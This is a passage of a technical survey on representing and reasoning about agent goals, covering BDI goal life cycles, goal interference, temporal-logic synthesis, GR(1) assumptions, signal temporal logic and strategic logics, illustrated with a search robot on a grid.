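`Goal(s, P, f)` and GOAL's goal base both describe a state that the agent should reach at some time. The search robot must also never let its battery run flat, and this goal has no such end state. To accommodate goals like this, van Riemsdijk and colleagues sorted the goals found in agent languages into a taxonomy. Declarative goals concern either a single state (achieve and query goals) or many states (maintenance goals). Procedural goals concern actions, and the only procedural type in the taxonomy is the perform goal.

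Each type of goal corresponds to an LTL formula. In the table, `G` again means "always", `B` means that the agent believes something, and `done(a)` is true just after the agent performs `a`.

| Type | Formula | For the search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | `F p` | `F found` |
| Maintain | `G p` | `G ¬flat` |
| Perform | `F done(a)` | `F done(sweep)` |
| Query | `F (B p ∨ B ¬p)` | `F (B on9 ∨ B ¬on9)` |

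The robot's two demands are thus an achievement goal and a maintenance goal. Finding the person differs from a query about where they are. Once the robot knows that the first eight squares are empty, it can conclude that the person is on square 9. This answers the query, but `found` also requires the robot to go there.

Maintenance goals also come in two weaker forms. A time-limited goal, `p U q`, requires p only until q comes true. If the robot's goal is `¬flat U found`, it may press on from square 4 with three units of charge and reach the person on square 9 with an empty battery. `G ¬flat` forbids this. The instruction "find the survivor and look after your battery" could mean either. (Van Riemsdijk and colleagues suggest `F p ∧ ((G q) U p)` for maintaining q while achieving p, but this is stronger than they seem to intend. Unless p is already true, `G q` must hold at the start, so q has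 to stay true for ever. `q U p` is enough.)

A *reactive* maintenance goal, `G (¬p → F p)`, lets p become false as long as it becomes true again later. Since "eventually" includes the present, the formula is equivalent to `G F p`, and it doesn't limit how often p fails or for how long. For `¬flat`, a repair would come too late. As with the museum robot's battery pattern, the programmer therefore has to apply the reactive form to an earlier warning, such as the charge falling below five units.

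### From adoption to dropping

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also describe a goal's life cycle. A goal starts out *suspended* when an agent adopts it. After activating it, the agent can make a plan for it and carry out that plan. The agent may later suspend the goal again, keeping the plan so that it can continue from the same step, or drop the goal together with its plan.

Each goal has two lists of conditions that trigger these changes. One applies while a plan is in progress, the other when the goal has no plan or its plan has finished. The types of goal differ only in what the lists contain:

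| Type | While a plan is in progress | When there is no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve, with success s and failure f | drop if s or f | drop if s or f; otherwise activate |
| Perform | no conditions | drop if a plan has succeeded; otherwise activate |
| Reactive maintenance of p | no conditions | suspend if p; activate if not p |

A query goal is an achievement goal whose success condition is that the agent knows whether a proposition p is true. The agent checks the goal's conditions before every step. If a plan ends and no condition for suspending or dropping the goal is met, the agent makes another plan.

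Because the cell for maintenance is empty, the robot may suspend a maintenance goal only after its plan has finished. If a human crew fits a fresh battery while the robot is driving to the charger, the robot still completes the trip. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues don't cover preventive maintenance, in which the agent acts before p becomes false. Preventive maintenance sometimes requires an agent to refrain from an action, which is hard to express as simple conditions on its beliefs.

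Now suppose the robot is on square 4 with three units of charge, and it has the achievement goal `found` and a reactive goal of having at least five units. By the table, both goals become active, one with a plan to search the bottom row and the other with a plan to go to the charger. The programmer can prevent the clash by adding a condition to both lists for `found`, which suspends it while the charge is low and the person still missing, and allowing activation only when the charge is sufficient:

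| Robot's situation | `found` | Charge goal |
|---|---|---|
| Square 4, three units | suspended | active |
| Square 1, eight units | active | suspended |
| Square 9, four units, person found | dropped | active |

This works because the programmer foresaw the conflict. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues assume that the agent's planning prevents interference between goals, but they don't specify how.

### Aborting, suspending and resuming

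*An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) expands the life cycle to five states, with a Mars rover as the example. A new goal is *pending* until the agent decides what to do with it. When the agent activates it, an achievement goal becomes *active*, while a maintenance goal moves to *monitoring*, where the agent watches the condition but runs no plan. The maintenance goal becomes active when the condition fails or the agent predicts that it will. The other two states are *suspended* and *aborting*.

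An agent that can predict when a condition it must maintain will fail can act to prevent the failure. The rover, for example, should keep its battery at 10% or above. If the charge drops below that, the rover adopts the goal of recharging to at least 30%. If it only predicts a drop, it adopts the goal of charging to at least 60%. Harland and colleagues leave the method of prediction to the designer.

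Some changes in a goal's state happen when a condition is met, such as when the goal succeeds. Others happen when the agent makes a decision, which it records as a belief such as `suspend(g)`. The rules specify what happens after the decision but not how the agent makes it. Any change in a goal's state takes precedence over the next step of a plan.

They also distinguish dropping a goal from aborting it. A rover that drops a science experiment stops, while one that aborts it first carries out a clean-up procedure, such as notifying mission control. The order of clean-up matters when goals have subgoals. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) shows this with an office assistant program that is helping an employee, Alice, to submit a conference paper and has asked her manager for clearance to publish.

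If Alice learns that she cannot attend the conference, the program aborts the whole task from the bottom up, first withdrawing the clearance request and then cancelling the paper's company-assigned number. If she only suspends work on the paper, the program works from the top down, because suspending a task may mean aborting some of its subtasks. In her company, the program must withdraw the clearance request in this case too, and resubmit it if she resumes.

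The program doesn't resume a task automatically when the reason for suspending it disappears, because by then there may be no money left for travel, and it should abort the task instead. Harland and colleagues compared six agent platforms. Some could suspend a goal, but none let the programmer attach a clean-up procedure to the suspension. In their own design, they assume that such procedures always finish and never fail, which they admit is unrealistic. If one does fail, the agent just stops executing it.

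### Separate life cycles in Jadex

Jadex, a Java-based platform from the University of Hamburg, has a general life cycle for all goals and a more detailed one for each type. *Goal Representation for BDI Agent Systems* (Braubach, Pokahr and colleagues, 2005) divides an agent's adopted goals into options, active goals and suspended goals. An option is a goal the agent could pursue but has put off, perhaps in favour of something more important. A goal is suspended while its context is wrong, as a night patrol is during the day. When night falls, the patrol becomes an option again, and the agent then decides whether to activate it. Braubach and colleagues compare this to an operating system, where a blocked process must become ready before it can run.

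The types differ in what happens while a goal is active:

- A **perform** goal ends when its plans have finished. A `redo` flag makes the agent start again, so that a museum robot keeps patrolling.
- An **achieve** goal ends as soon as its target condition is true. It fails if its failure condition comes true or if the agent runs out of plans and none has completed. If a plan has completed but the agent cannot tell whether the target is true, the goal ends as "unknown".
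- A **query** goal works in the same way, with the target that an answer is available. If the agent already knows the answer, it does nothing.
- A **maintain** goal stays idle until its condition fails, and it has no final state. If the agent has no plan that can restore the condition, the goal becomes "unmaintainable", and a `recur` flag makes the agent try again from time to time.

If a search robot's camera is too blurred to show whether anyone is on square 9, the robot would end its search as "unknown". In basic AgentSpeak, the completed plan would count as success, and in CAN the robot would start the search again.

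Jadex also separates the condition that triggers a repair from the one that ends it, much as the museum robot's AgentSpeak pattern did. Braubach and colleagues point out that without a separate end condition, a cleaning robot would leave the charging station as soon as its battery returned to the level that triggered recharging.

These designs differ in how they handle a goal for which the agent has no plan. Harland and colleagues have the agent drop an achievement goal when it has no plan for it, because keeping such goals might leave the agent with many suspended ones. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, object that people have goals they can do nothing about, such as wanting their football team to win. They extend Jadex so that a goal can stay active without a plan. The agent can then start work when a suitable plan becomes available, and until then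 it avoids less important goals that would conflict with the active one. They therefore also reject van Riemsdijk and colleagues' definition of a goal, which requires the agent to put effort into it.

In the 2005 version of Jadex, the programmer still had to resolve conflicts by hand. For example, the cleaning robot's patrol goal had a context condition that suspended it while the battery was charging.

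### Detecting interference

An agent that cannot detect conflicts between its goals may work against itself, and Winikoff finds in *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* that most agent platforms provide no way to detect them. Solutions usually start from the goal-plan tree, which lists the plans for each goal and the subgoals of each plan. To achieve a goal, an agent needs only one of the listed plans to succeed, but that plan requires all its subgoals to be achieved.

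Thangarajah and colleagues used this tree to summarise what a goal may require. Working up from the basic actions, the agent calculates the least and the most of a resource that each goal could consume. For a plan, it adds up the figures for the steps. For a goal with several plans, the minimum comes from the plan that uses the least, and the maximum comes from the plan that uses the most, or from several plans combined if the agent may try another after a failure. The agent then compares the totals for all its goals with the amount it has. If the minimum total exceeds that amount, the goals certainly conflict. If the maximum total is within it, the goals are safe. Otherwise, whether they conflict depends on which plans the agent uses and how they turn out.

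The search robot is on square 4 with three units of charge, and the person is on 7, 8 or 9. It wants to search these squares in order and get back to the charger. If the person is on 7, this takes one move out and two back, and if the person is on 9, it takes three out and four back. The robot can also recharge before it starts:

| Situation | Charge | Least needed | Most needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
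| On 4, search at once | 3 | 3 | 7 | possible conflict |
| On 7, nobody there, search on | 2 | 4 | 6 | certain conflict |
| On 1 after recharging, then search | 8 | 4 | 8 | safe |

From square 4, the robot could check square 7 and still have enough charge to return to the charger. But if nobody is there and it keeps searching, its battery will run out before it gets back. Recharging first is safe wherever the person is, although in the worst case the robot uses its last unit of charge as it enters the charger's square.

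Goals can also interfere through their effects. *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) summarises these effects in a similar way, separating those a goal will definitely have from those it has only under some plans. Suppose the robot has to lift a slab on square 8 and measure gas on square 2. If it alternates between steps of the two plans, it may drive to square 8 and then leave for square 2 before lifting the slab, which wastes the first trip. The agent can prevent this by protecting the condition "on square 8" from the moment it arrives until it has lifted the slab, delaying any step that would make the condition false.

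X-JACK, an extension of the commercial platform JACK, combines reasoning about resources and effects with a search for steps that serve two goals at once. In experiments against ordinary JACK, the extra reasoning added little overhead, even with many interactions, and its benefit was statistically significant even when interactions were relatively rare. However, summaries can grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans. Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) describe an alternative that needs no summaries in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*. It turns the goal-plan tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as the agent completes steps.

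### Deciding which goal to put off

An agent that detects a conflict between goals needs a reason to prefer one over another. It can consider how much it has already done towards each. *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) extends the summaries of resources and effects to estimate this progress.

A simpler way to choose between conflicting goals is to rank them in a fixed order. In a logic that Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance published in 2010, each goal is a set of possible histories with its own priority level. The agent starts with all the histories it considers possible and goes through its goals from most to least important. For each goal, it keeps only the remaining histories that satisfy the goal. If none would be left, it skips the goal.

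Suppose the robot knows that the person is on square 9 and ranks its goals as follows:

1. Never run flat.
2. Find the person.
3. Find the person within three moves.

From square 4 with three units of charge, many histories satisfy the top goal, and some of these also satisfy the second by going through the charger. None of them satisfies the third goal, reaching square 9 within three moves, because that would empty the battery. The robot therefore skips the third goal but keeps it on the list. If a crew brings a fresh battery, all three goals are compatible again and the robot takes the direct route. If the third goal had been at the top of the list, the robot would have let its battery run flat.

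The ranking is strict, so the agent gives up any number of less important goals for a single more important one. In Leask's *GROVE*, the agent instead compares whole courses of action. It works out the possible ways to carry out each of its goals, and then the orders in which it could combine their steps. It discards the combinations it could not execute and commits to the one it most prefers among the rest.

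For the robot on square 4, let one goal be to search squares 7, 8 and 9 in that order and the other to visit the charger on square 1. There are four ways to combine them:

| Order of squares | Result |
|---|---|
| 1, 7, 8, 9 | feasible, five moves |
| 7, 1, 8, 9 | feasible, seven moves |
| 7, 8, 1, 9 | flat on the way to the charger |
| 7, 8, 9, 1 | flat on square 9 |

The robot recharges first if it prefers fewer moves, but if its top priority is checking square 7 quickly, it goes there and then turns back.

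Leask takes the standard of rationality from Grant and colleagues, who require an agent's intentions to be compatible with its beliefs and one another, and to be the best available. GROVE places more constraints on what an agent may do than Harland and colleagues' life cycle, which leaves such decisions to the designer.

The drawback is the number of combinations. Two plans of ten steps each can be combined in 184,756 ways, and three such plans in more than five trillion. Leask therefore also defines a bounded version, which examines only a sample, and states conditions under which the agent still commits to a rational course of action. But a sample can miss the good options. If the robot picked two of its four orders at random, it would have a one-in-six chance of missing both feasible orders.

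## Goals written as temporal formulas for planning and synthesis

The agents described so far depend on plans or rules that a programmer wrote. In another line of research, the designer writes the goal as a temporal formula and describes the agent's environment, and an algorithm works out the agent's behaviour. Planning researchers call these goals *temporally extended* because they can constrain the whole course of events, as "never run flat" does, and not only the final state.

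### Tasks that end

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, which suits a robot that patrols forever. A search ends, so LTLf, a logic of finite traces, suits it better. LTLf has the same operators as LTL, but "eventually" means at or before the last state, "always" means through the last state, and `X p` is false in the last state because no state follows it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) also adopts LTLf for the plans of language-model agents because a plan is a finite sequence of actions.

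Researchers had often applied LTL formulas to finite traces with little discussion of what changes. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that some familiar formulas take on a quite different meaning. Here is one of them, with `at1` for "the robot is on the charger":

`G F at1`

On an infinite trace, the formula requires the robot to return to the charger infinitely often. On a finite trace, it requires only that the robot end on the charger, because the formula must also hold in the last state, where "eventually" can only refer to that state. A designer who wanted regular recharging during a long search could get a robot that recharges once, when the search is over. The formula `G F at1 ∧ G F at9` describes a patrol between two squares on infinite traces, but on finite traces it is a contradiction, since the robot cannot end on both.

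LTLf also cannot express some simple patterns, such as a trace with an even number of states. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore define a richer logic, LDLf, which adds regular expressions. An LDLf formula can require p to hold every time the agent has carried out a certain program, so the logic can combine declarative and procedural goals.

### From formula to automaton to plan

The search robot's goal, to find the person and never run flat, is

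`F found ∧ G ¬flat`

The algorithm begins by turning this formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a trace state by state and records how far the goal has got. Every LTLf formula has a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the finite traces on which the formula is true. For this goal, it needs three states:

| Automaton state | If the battery is flat | If `found` and not flat | If neither |
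|---|---|---|---|
| Searching (start) | go to Failed | go to Done | stay |
| Done (accepting) | go to Failed | stay | stay |
| Failed | stay | stay | stay |

A trace satisfies the goal if the automaton is in Done when the trace ends.

Next, the algorithm combines the automaton with a model of the grid. Suppose the robot knows that the person is on square 9. A combined state consists of the robot's square, its charge and the state of the automaton, so there are at most 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 of them. An arrow goes from one combined state to another if the robot can get from the first to the second in a single move.

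The remaining step is an ordinary search for a path to Done. From square 4 with three units of charge, the direct route 4, 5, 6, 9 ends in Failed because the battery is flat on arrival. The shortest successful path has five moves and goes through the charger, for example 4, 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, which leaves four units of charge. The designer does not have to write a recharging plan or work out the guard `charge < 5`. If rubble blocks the way from 6 to 9, the designer removes that arrow from the model and the search finds a route through 8.

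For infinite traces, the algorithm uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains how to find an infinite plan by searching a finite graph for a "lasso", a path that leads to a cycle containing an accepting state. For the patrol between squares 1 and 9, the robot could go from 4 to 1 and then repeat the edge loop 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 8, 7, 4, 1 for ever, recharging on each round.

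### Synthesis against an environment

That five-move plan works only because the robot knows where the person is. If it doesn't, it needs a strategy that covers every case and chooses each move based on what it has found so far. In reactive synthesis, the designer divides the propositions into those the agent controls and those it does not. The algorithm looks for a strategy that makes the formula true whatever values the uncontrolled propositions take. A formula is *realizable* if such a strategy exists.

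De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, treat this as a game between the agent and its environment, played on the automaton. The algorithm works backwards from the goal:

1. Mark every position in which the automaton accepts.
2. Mark every position where the agent has a move that leads to a marked position, whatever the environment does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

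The agent has a winning strategy exactly when the starting position is marked. The strategy is to always choose a move that leads to a position marked in an earlier round than the current one.

Let the robot be on square 4 again, with squares 7, 8 and 9 unsearched and the person on one of them. The environment decides which:

| Robot's square | Still unsearched | Charge | Can the robot be sure to win? |
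|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 1 | no, because the battery is flat on reaching 9 |
| 7 | 8, 9 | 2 | yes, but only by returning to the charger |
| 1 | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | yes, within four moves |
| 4 | 7, 8, 9 | 3 | yes, within five moves |

Checking square 7 first could take seven moves, so the strategy sends the robot to the charger first, then to squares 7, 8 and 9. The AgentSpeak plans P1 and P2 produce the same behaviour, but the algorithm also proves that its strategy succeeds wherever the person is.

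### What synthesis costs

Solving the game takes time linear in the number of states of the automaton. However, translating an LTLf formula into a nondeterministic automaton can increase its size exponentially, and making that automaton deterministic can do so again. For a formula of size n, the resulting bound grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is 65,536 for n = 4 and more than four billion for n = 5. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. Conditional planning, where the agent sees everything and only has to reach some state, skips the step that makes the automaton deterministic and takes only singly exponential time.

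LTL and LTLf synthesis are both 2EXPTIME-complete, but LTL synthesis has been much harder in practice. Making an automaton deterministic is notoriously difficult for infinite traces, though routine for finite ones, and De Giacomo and Vardi found virtually no tools for the infinite case when they wrote. Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* that two tools, Strix and SemML, have since dominated the LTL tracks of the synthesis competition SYNTCOMP. Both first rewrite the formula as a combination of simpler ones, which they can translate separately. LTLf synthesis is approaching the speed and scale of model checking.

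Weinhuber and colleagues connect the two cases through LTLf+, a logic whose formulas describe the finite beginnings of an infinite trace. For example, the patrol's formula `G F at1` translates to the condition that infinitely many of these beginnings end on the charger. They give the first translation from LTL into LTLf+, which allows techniques for finite automata to be applied to goals that never end. The worst case is still doubly exponential.

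The search robot's goal belongs to an easier class even on infinite traces. It requires that something good happen and that something bad never happen, and such combinations are called obligations. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) describes faster methods for them, which are now part of version 2.15 of the software library Spot. That version also extends Spot's LTLf tool, ltlfsynt, to agents that cannot observe everything. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) explains that this extension works with belief states, much as the robot could keep a set of squares where the person may be.

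### Why a goal needs assumptions

Now suppose that rubble blocks both ways into square 9, where the person is, and that a human crew can clear it. If the environment may do anything at all, the crew may never come, and no strategy can guarantee a rescue. The designer has to assume something about the crew, for instance `G F clear`, that the way is open again and again. The robot then has to find the person only if the assumption is true:

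`G F clear → F found`

Goals of this kind fit a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) ranks GR(1) with LTLf as one of the two major successes of reactive synthesis. Its central formula says that if every assumption `a` holds again and again, so does every guarantee `g`:

`(G F a1 ∧ … ∧ G F am) → (G F g1 ∧ … ∧ G F gn)`

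The designer can add rules about starting positions and single steps, such as `G ¬flat`. `F found` also fits, because once a person is found, they stay found, so `F found` is equivalent to `G F found`.

Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, solve such games in a number of steps proportional to m × n × N², where N is the number of states and each step processes a whole set of states at once. N can still grow exponentially with the number of variables, but the method avoids the second exponential of full LTL. They used it to generate an arbiter for a hardware bus from an industrial specification. However, GR(1) can express less than LTL.

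### Winning by breaking the assumption

An implication is also true when its first half is false, so a careless assumption can make a goal trivial. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) gives the extreme case, in which the assumption is `false` and any behaviour realizes every specification.

A more realistic mistake is an assumption that the agent itself can break. Suppose the crew cannot work while the robot stands on square 8. The robot can achieve its goal as intended by recharging, waiting on square 6 and driving in when the way opens. But it can also park on square 8 forever. The way then never opens, so the assumption `G F clear` is false and the robot satisfies its formula without finding anyone. Both strategies satisfy the formula, so the algorithm may return either. If the designer weakens the assumption to `G F (clear ∨ at8)`, parking on square 8 no longer breaks it, and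 the robot has to look for the person.

Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, describe a vacuum cleaner with the same loophole. It must keep visiting every room if all the doors keep opening, so it can win by blocking one. They point out two further faults in the standard approach. First, if a single door stays shut, the robot no longer has to clean any room, even those it could reach. Second, the algorithm assumes an adversarial environment, which can open each door while the robot is far away and shut it as the robot arrives, so the algorithm may find no strategy even for an ordinary flat.

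Designers can test for the loophole before synthesis by replacing the agent's guarantees with an impossible one. If the agent can still win, it must do so by making an assumption false. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, include this test in a system that generates controllers for real robots, including a quadcopter. They also inspect each finished strategy, because some met their specification but could enter cycles from which the robot could not reach the intended goal. These faulty strategies came from one way of stating that a failed action will succeed if the robot retries it often enough. Only one of the formulations they compared gave working controllers throughout.

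Krishna and colleagues instead change how the robot acts. Their algorithm computes a strategy for every subset of the assumptions, and each strategy leaves the environment able to satisfy all of them. While the robot runs, it estimates from experience which doors keep opening and increasingly uses the strategy for that subset. In their tests, its choice of strategy settled after a few hundred steps. The proof that it settles requires that this choice not affect which doors keep opening. That condition would fail if a person shut a door whenever the robot came near. The number of strategies also doubles with each added assumption.

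A finite task like the search robot's may still need an assumption about infinite traces, because nobody can say in advance how long the crew will take. For such tasks, Zhu, De Giacomo and colleagues combine an LTLf goal for the agent with a GR(1) description of the environment.

### Measuring how well a goal is met

The formula `G ¬flat` is equally true of a robot with one unit of charge and one with eight. Signal temporal logic (STL), introduced in 2004, replaces true-or-false propositions with measured quantities and adds time limits to the operators. The formula `G[0,5] (charge ≥ 2)` is true if the charge stays at two or more from time 0 to time 5.

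STL also assigns each formula a number, its *robustness*, which is positive if the behaviour satisfies the formula with something to spare and negative if it violates it. Tumova and colleagues give the rules:

- For `charge ≥ 2`, the robustness is the charge minus 2.
- For "not", change the sign.
- For "and", take the smaller of the two values.
- For "eventually", take the largest value in the time interval.
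- For "always", take the smallest.

Suppose the robot makes one move per unit of time and reads its charge on each square. These are three ways of setting out from square 4 with three units:

| Route | Charge at times 0 to 5 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Charger first, then 9 | 3, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Square 7 first, then charger | 3, 2, 1, 8, 7, 6 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Straight to 9 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

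The first two routes both satisfy `G ¬flat`, but only the first keeps the reserve. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) explains that robustness also measures how much noise a behaviour can tolerate. On the first route, the formula stays true as long as every reading is off by less than one unit.

When a formula mixes different quantities, the number depends on the units chosen for each. Suppose the robot must also come within half a metre of the person by time 5. Measured in metres, this requirement can score at most 0.5, so it determines the total on the first route, and saving more charge doesn't raise that total. If the designer measures the distance in centimetres, the same requirement scores 50 and the battery requirement determines the total.

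A planner can search for the motion with the highest robustness. Tumova and colleagues describe two common methods. Mixed-integer programming introduces yes-or-no variables for the time steps and finds the best solution if the rest of the problem is linear or convex. It slows down as formulas and motions get longer. The other method smooths out the jumps between smallest and largest values, which is faster but may find only a locally best solution. Synthesis for STL is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case.

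### Compared with BDI programs

A BDI programmer who forgets a guard may not discover the mistake until the robot's battery runs out. Given enough time and memory, synthesis for LTL or LTLf either returns a strategy that works in every case the model allows or proves that none exists. If none exists, the environment has a winning strategy, called a counterstrategy, which the designer can study to see which assumption is missing.

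Synthesis does most of its computation before the robot runs. This may take very long, but the robot then only has to look up its next move, and the designer can reuse the controller. A BDI agent chooses what to do while it runs, with little computation at each step. It can also take on a new goal at once if its library has a plan for it, whereas a synthesized controller serves only the formula it came from.

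The guarantee holds only if the world behaves as the model assumes. Suppose the robot's battery has aged and now holds four units instead of eight. In the model, the robot always has eight units on the charger, so the strategy need not specify what to do there with four. If the robot carries on to squares 7, 8 and 9, it runs flat on 9. The AgentSpeak program keeps the robot from running flat but does not find the person either. Its guard checks the actual charge, so P1 keeps applying and the robot stays on the charger. *INPROVF* (2025) addresses such failures by using language models to repair robot controllers whose assumptions have turned out to be false.

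A synthesized controller need not contain the formula that produced it. A robot whose controller lacks the formula gets stuck in a situation its model doesn't cover, like the AgentSpeak robot beside the rubble. It could recover if its designer had stored the formula on board and let the robot correct its model and rerun the synthesis from its current state.

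## Goals of several agents and what a coalition can guarantee

Synthesis for a single agent treats everything outside the agent, even a second robot that is there to help, as one opponent that may do anything. Logics of strategic ability represent each agent separately, so a designer can check what any group of agents could guarantee, no matter what the others do. The best known is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced in 1997.

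### Two robots and a slab

Suppose a slab closes off square 9, where the person lies. Two robots on square 5 can each go to square 6 or square 8 and pull the slab from there. The slab opens only if one robot pulls from each side. If both choose the same side, it stays shut, and they return to square 5 and try again. Each attempt counts as one step, and this example ignores the batteries.

This is a *concurrent game structure*, the standard model for ATL. It consists of:

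- a set of agents, here robots 1 and 2
- a set of states, here "shut" and "open", with the propositions that are true in each (`found` is true in "open")
- the moves available to each agent in each state
- a function that gives the next state for every combination of moves.

The agents move at the same time. From "shut", the next state is:

| | Robot 2 pulls from 6 | Robot 2 pulls from 8 |
|---|---|---|
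| **Robot 1 pulls from 6** | shut | open |
| **Robot 1 pulls from 8** | open | shut |

A strategy specifies an agent's move after each possible history. The formula `⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ` is true in a state if the agents in group A have strategies that together make φ true on every path that can result, whatever the other agents do.

`⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ F found` is true in "shut" because the robots can choose different sides. `⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F found` is false there because, for any strategy of robot 1, there is a path on which robot 2 picks the same side as robot 1 every time. This can happen by bad luck even if robot 2 is trying to help. By symmetry, robot 2 cannot guarantee success alone either.

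Robot 2 cannot guarantee failure either. `⟨⟨2⟩⟩ G ¬found` is false because robot 1 might always pick the other side. *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008) gives a small game with the same property, in which one player cannot force an outcome and the other cannot prevent it.

Rao and Georgeff's path operators are special cases of the coalition operator. `⟨⟨ ⟩⟩φ` means that φ is inevitable when the coalition is empty, and that φ is optional when the coalition contains all the agents.

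### Checking an ATL formula

To check `⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F found`, a model checker marks the states where `found` holds and works backwards, as in synthesis. It marks another state if the coalition has a joint move there that leads to a marked state whatever the other agents do. It marks the state "shut" in the first round for the pair, but never for robot 1 alone.

The running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time. But the number of transitions can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty robots with two moves each have 1,048,576 joint moves in every state. Laroussinie and colleagues show that if the model describes its transitions with compact conditions instead of a full table, the problem becomes Δ₃ᴾ-complete, which probably puts it well above NP.

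In ATL, every temporal operator needs its own coalition directly in front of it. The richer logic ATL* drops this restriction, and the difference matters for the original search robot. Suppose it is on square 4 with three units of charge, the person is on square 9, and the charger is broken. The ATL formula

`⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ F found ∧ ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ G ¬flat`

is true, because the robot can drive to square 9 or can stand still for ever. The ATL* formula

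`⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ (F found ∧ G ¬flat)`

is false, because no single strategy does both. Model checking for ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete, like LTL synthesis. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) adds a further demand on the same strategy, that some long-run average stay above a threshold. With one such average, the problem stays in the same complexity class.

### Strategy Logic and equilibrium

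ATL can express that a strategy exists, but it has no way to refer to that strategy again. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman's Strategy Logic gives strategies names. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended it from two players taking turns to any number of agents moving at once. In their logic, `∃x` and `∀x` range over strategies (they use a different notation for the two), and `(1,x)` assigns strategy x to robot 1. Here are three formulas for the slab:

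```
∃x ∀y (1,x)(2,y) F found      false
∀y ∃x (1,x)(2,y) F found      true
∃x    (1,x)(2,x) F found      false
```

The first is ATL's `⟨⟨1⟩⟩ F found`. In the second, robot 1's strategy may depend on robot 2's, so robot 1 can always pick the other side. In the third, both robots follow the same strategy and have seen the same history, so they choose the same side every time and the slab never opens. A designer who installs one deterministic program on both robots would have this problem, which ATL cannot express.

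Named strategies also make it possible to describe agents with different goals. Let robot 1 have the goal `F found`, and let robot 2 want to be on square 6 when they find the person. Call these goals ψ₁ and ψ₂. The robots' strategies are in *Nash equilibrium* if neither robot can gain by changing its own strategy while the other keeps to its own. Mogavero and colleagues' formula for this, with two agents, is:

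```
∃x₁ ∃x₂ (1,x₁)(2,x₂) [ ((∃y (1,y) ψ₁) → ψ₁)  ∧  ((∃y (2,y) ψ₂) → ψ₂) ]
```

In words, there is a pair of strategies under which any robot that *could* reach its goal by switching already does reach it. If each robot always pulls from the same side, there are four cases:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | ψ₁ | ψ₂ | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | met | met | yes |
| 6 | 8 | met | not met | yes |
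| 6 | 6 | not met | not met | no, robot 1 would switch |
| 8 | 8 | not met | not met | no, either would switch |

The second row is an equilibrium even though robot 2 misses its goal, because moving to square 6 would only leave the slab shut. It is a fragile one, though. Robot 2 could make that move at no cost to itself and spoil robot 1's success. Mogavero and colleagues define a *stability profile* to exclude such cases, and of the two equilibria only the first passes. If robot 2 instead wanted the slab to stay shut, there would be no equilibrium at all. Whatever the outcome, one of the robots would want to change sides. (Their formula covers only strategies without random choices.)

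This expressiveness makes model checking for Strategy Logic non-elementary in the length of the formula, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. The height of the tower grows with the number of alternations between `∃` and `∀`. For a fixed formula, the time is still polynomial in the size of the model. Mogavero and colleagues also found a fragment, limited to one goal at a time, that is no harder to model-check than ATL*. The equilibrium formula lies outside this fragment because it compares several goals under shared strategies. In *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, Enqvist and Goranko (2020) instead extend ATL with an operator that assigns each coalition its own temporal goal. They give complete axioms for this logic and prove it decidable.

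### Strategies an agent cannot recognise

In all these games, the robots can see the whole state. Suppose instead that the slab is gone, the person is on square 6 or square 8, and neither robot on square 5 can tell which. In ordinary ATL, `⟨⟨1⟩⟩ X found` is true in both cases because the strategy "go to whichever square the person is on" succeeds, but robot 1 cannot follow that strategy without knowing where the person is.

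The usual remedy is to allow only *uniform* strategies, which prescribe the same move after any two histories that the agent cannot tell apart. Robot 1 then has to choose between going to 6 and going to 8 in both cases. But this is not enough. If the person is in fact on square 6, then "go to 6" is a uniform strategy that succeeds, though the robot has no reason to pick it. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) separates three readings of "can":

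| Reading | Robot 1 alone | Both robots |
|---|---|---|
| Some uniform strategy succeeds | true | true |
| They know that some strategy succeeds (*de dicto*) | true | true |
| There is a strategy that they know succeeds (*de re*) | false | true |

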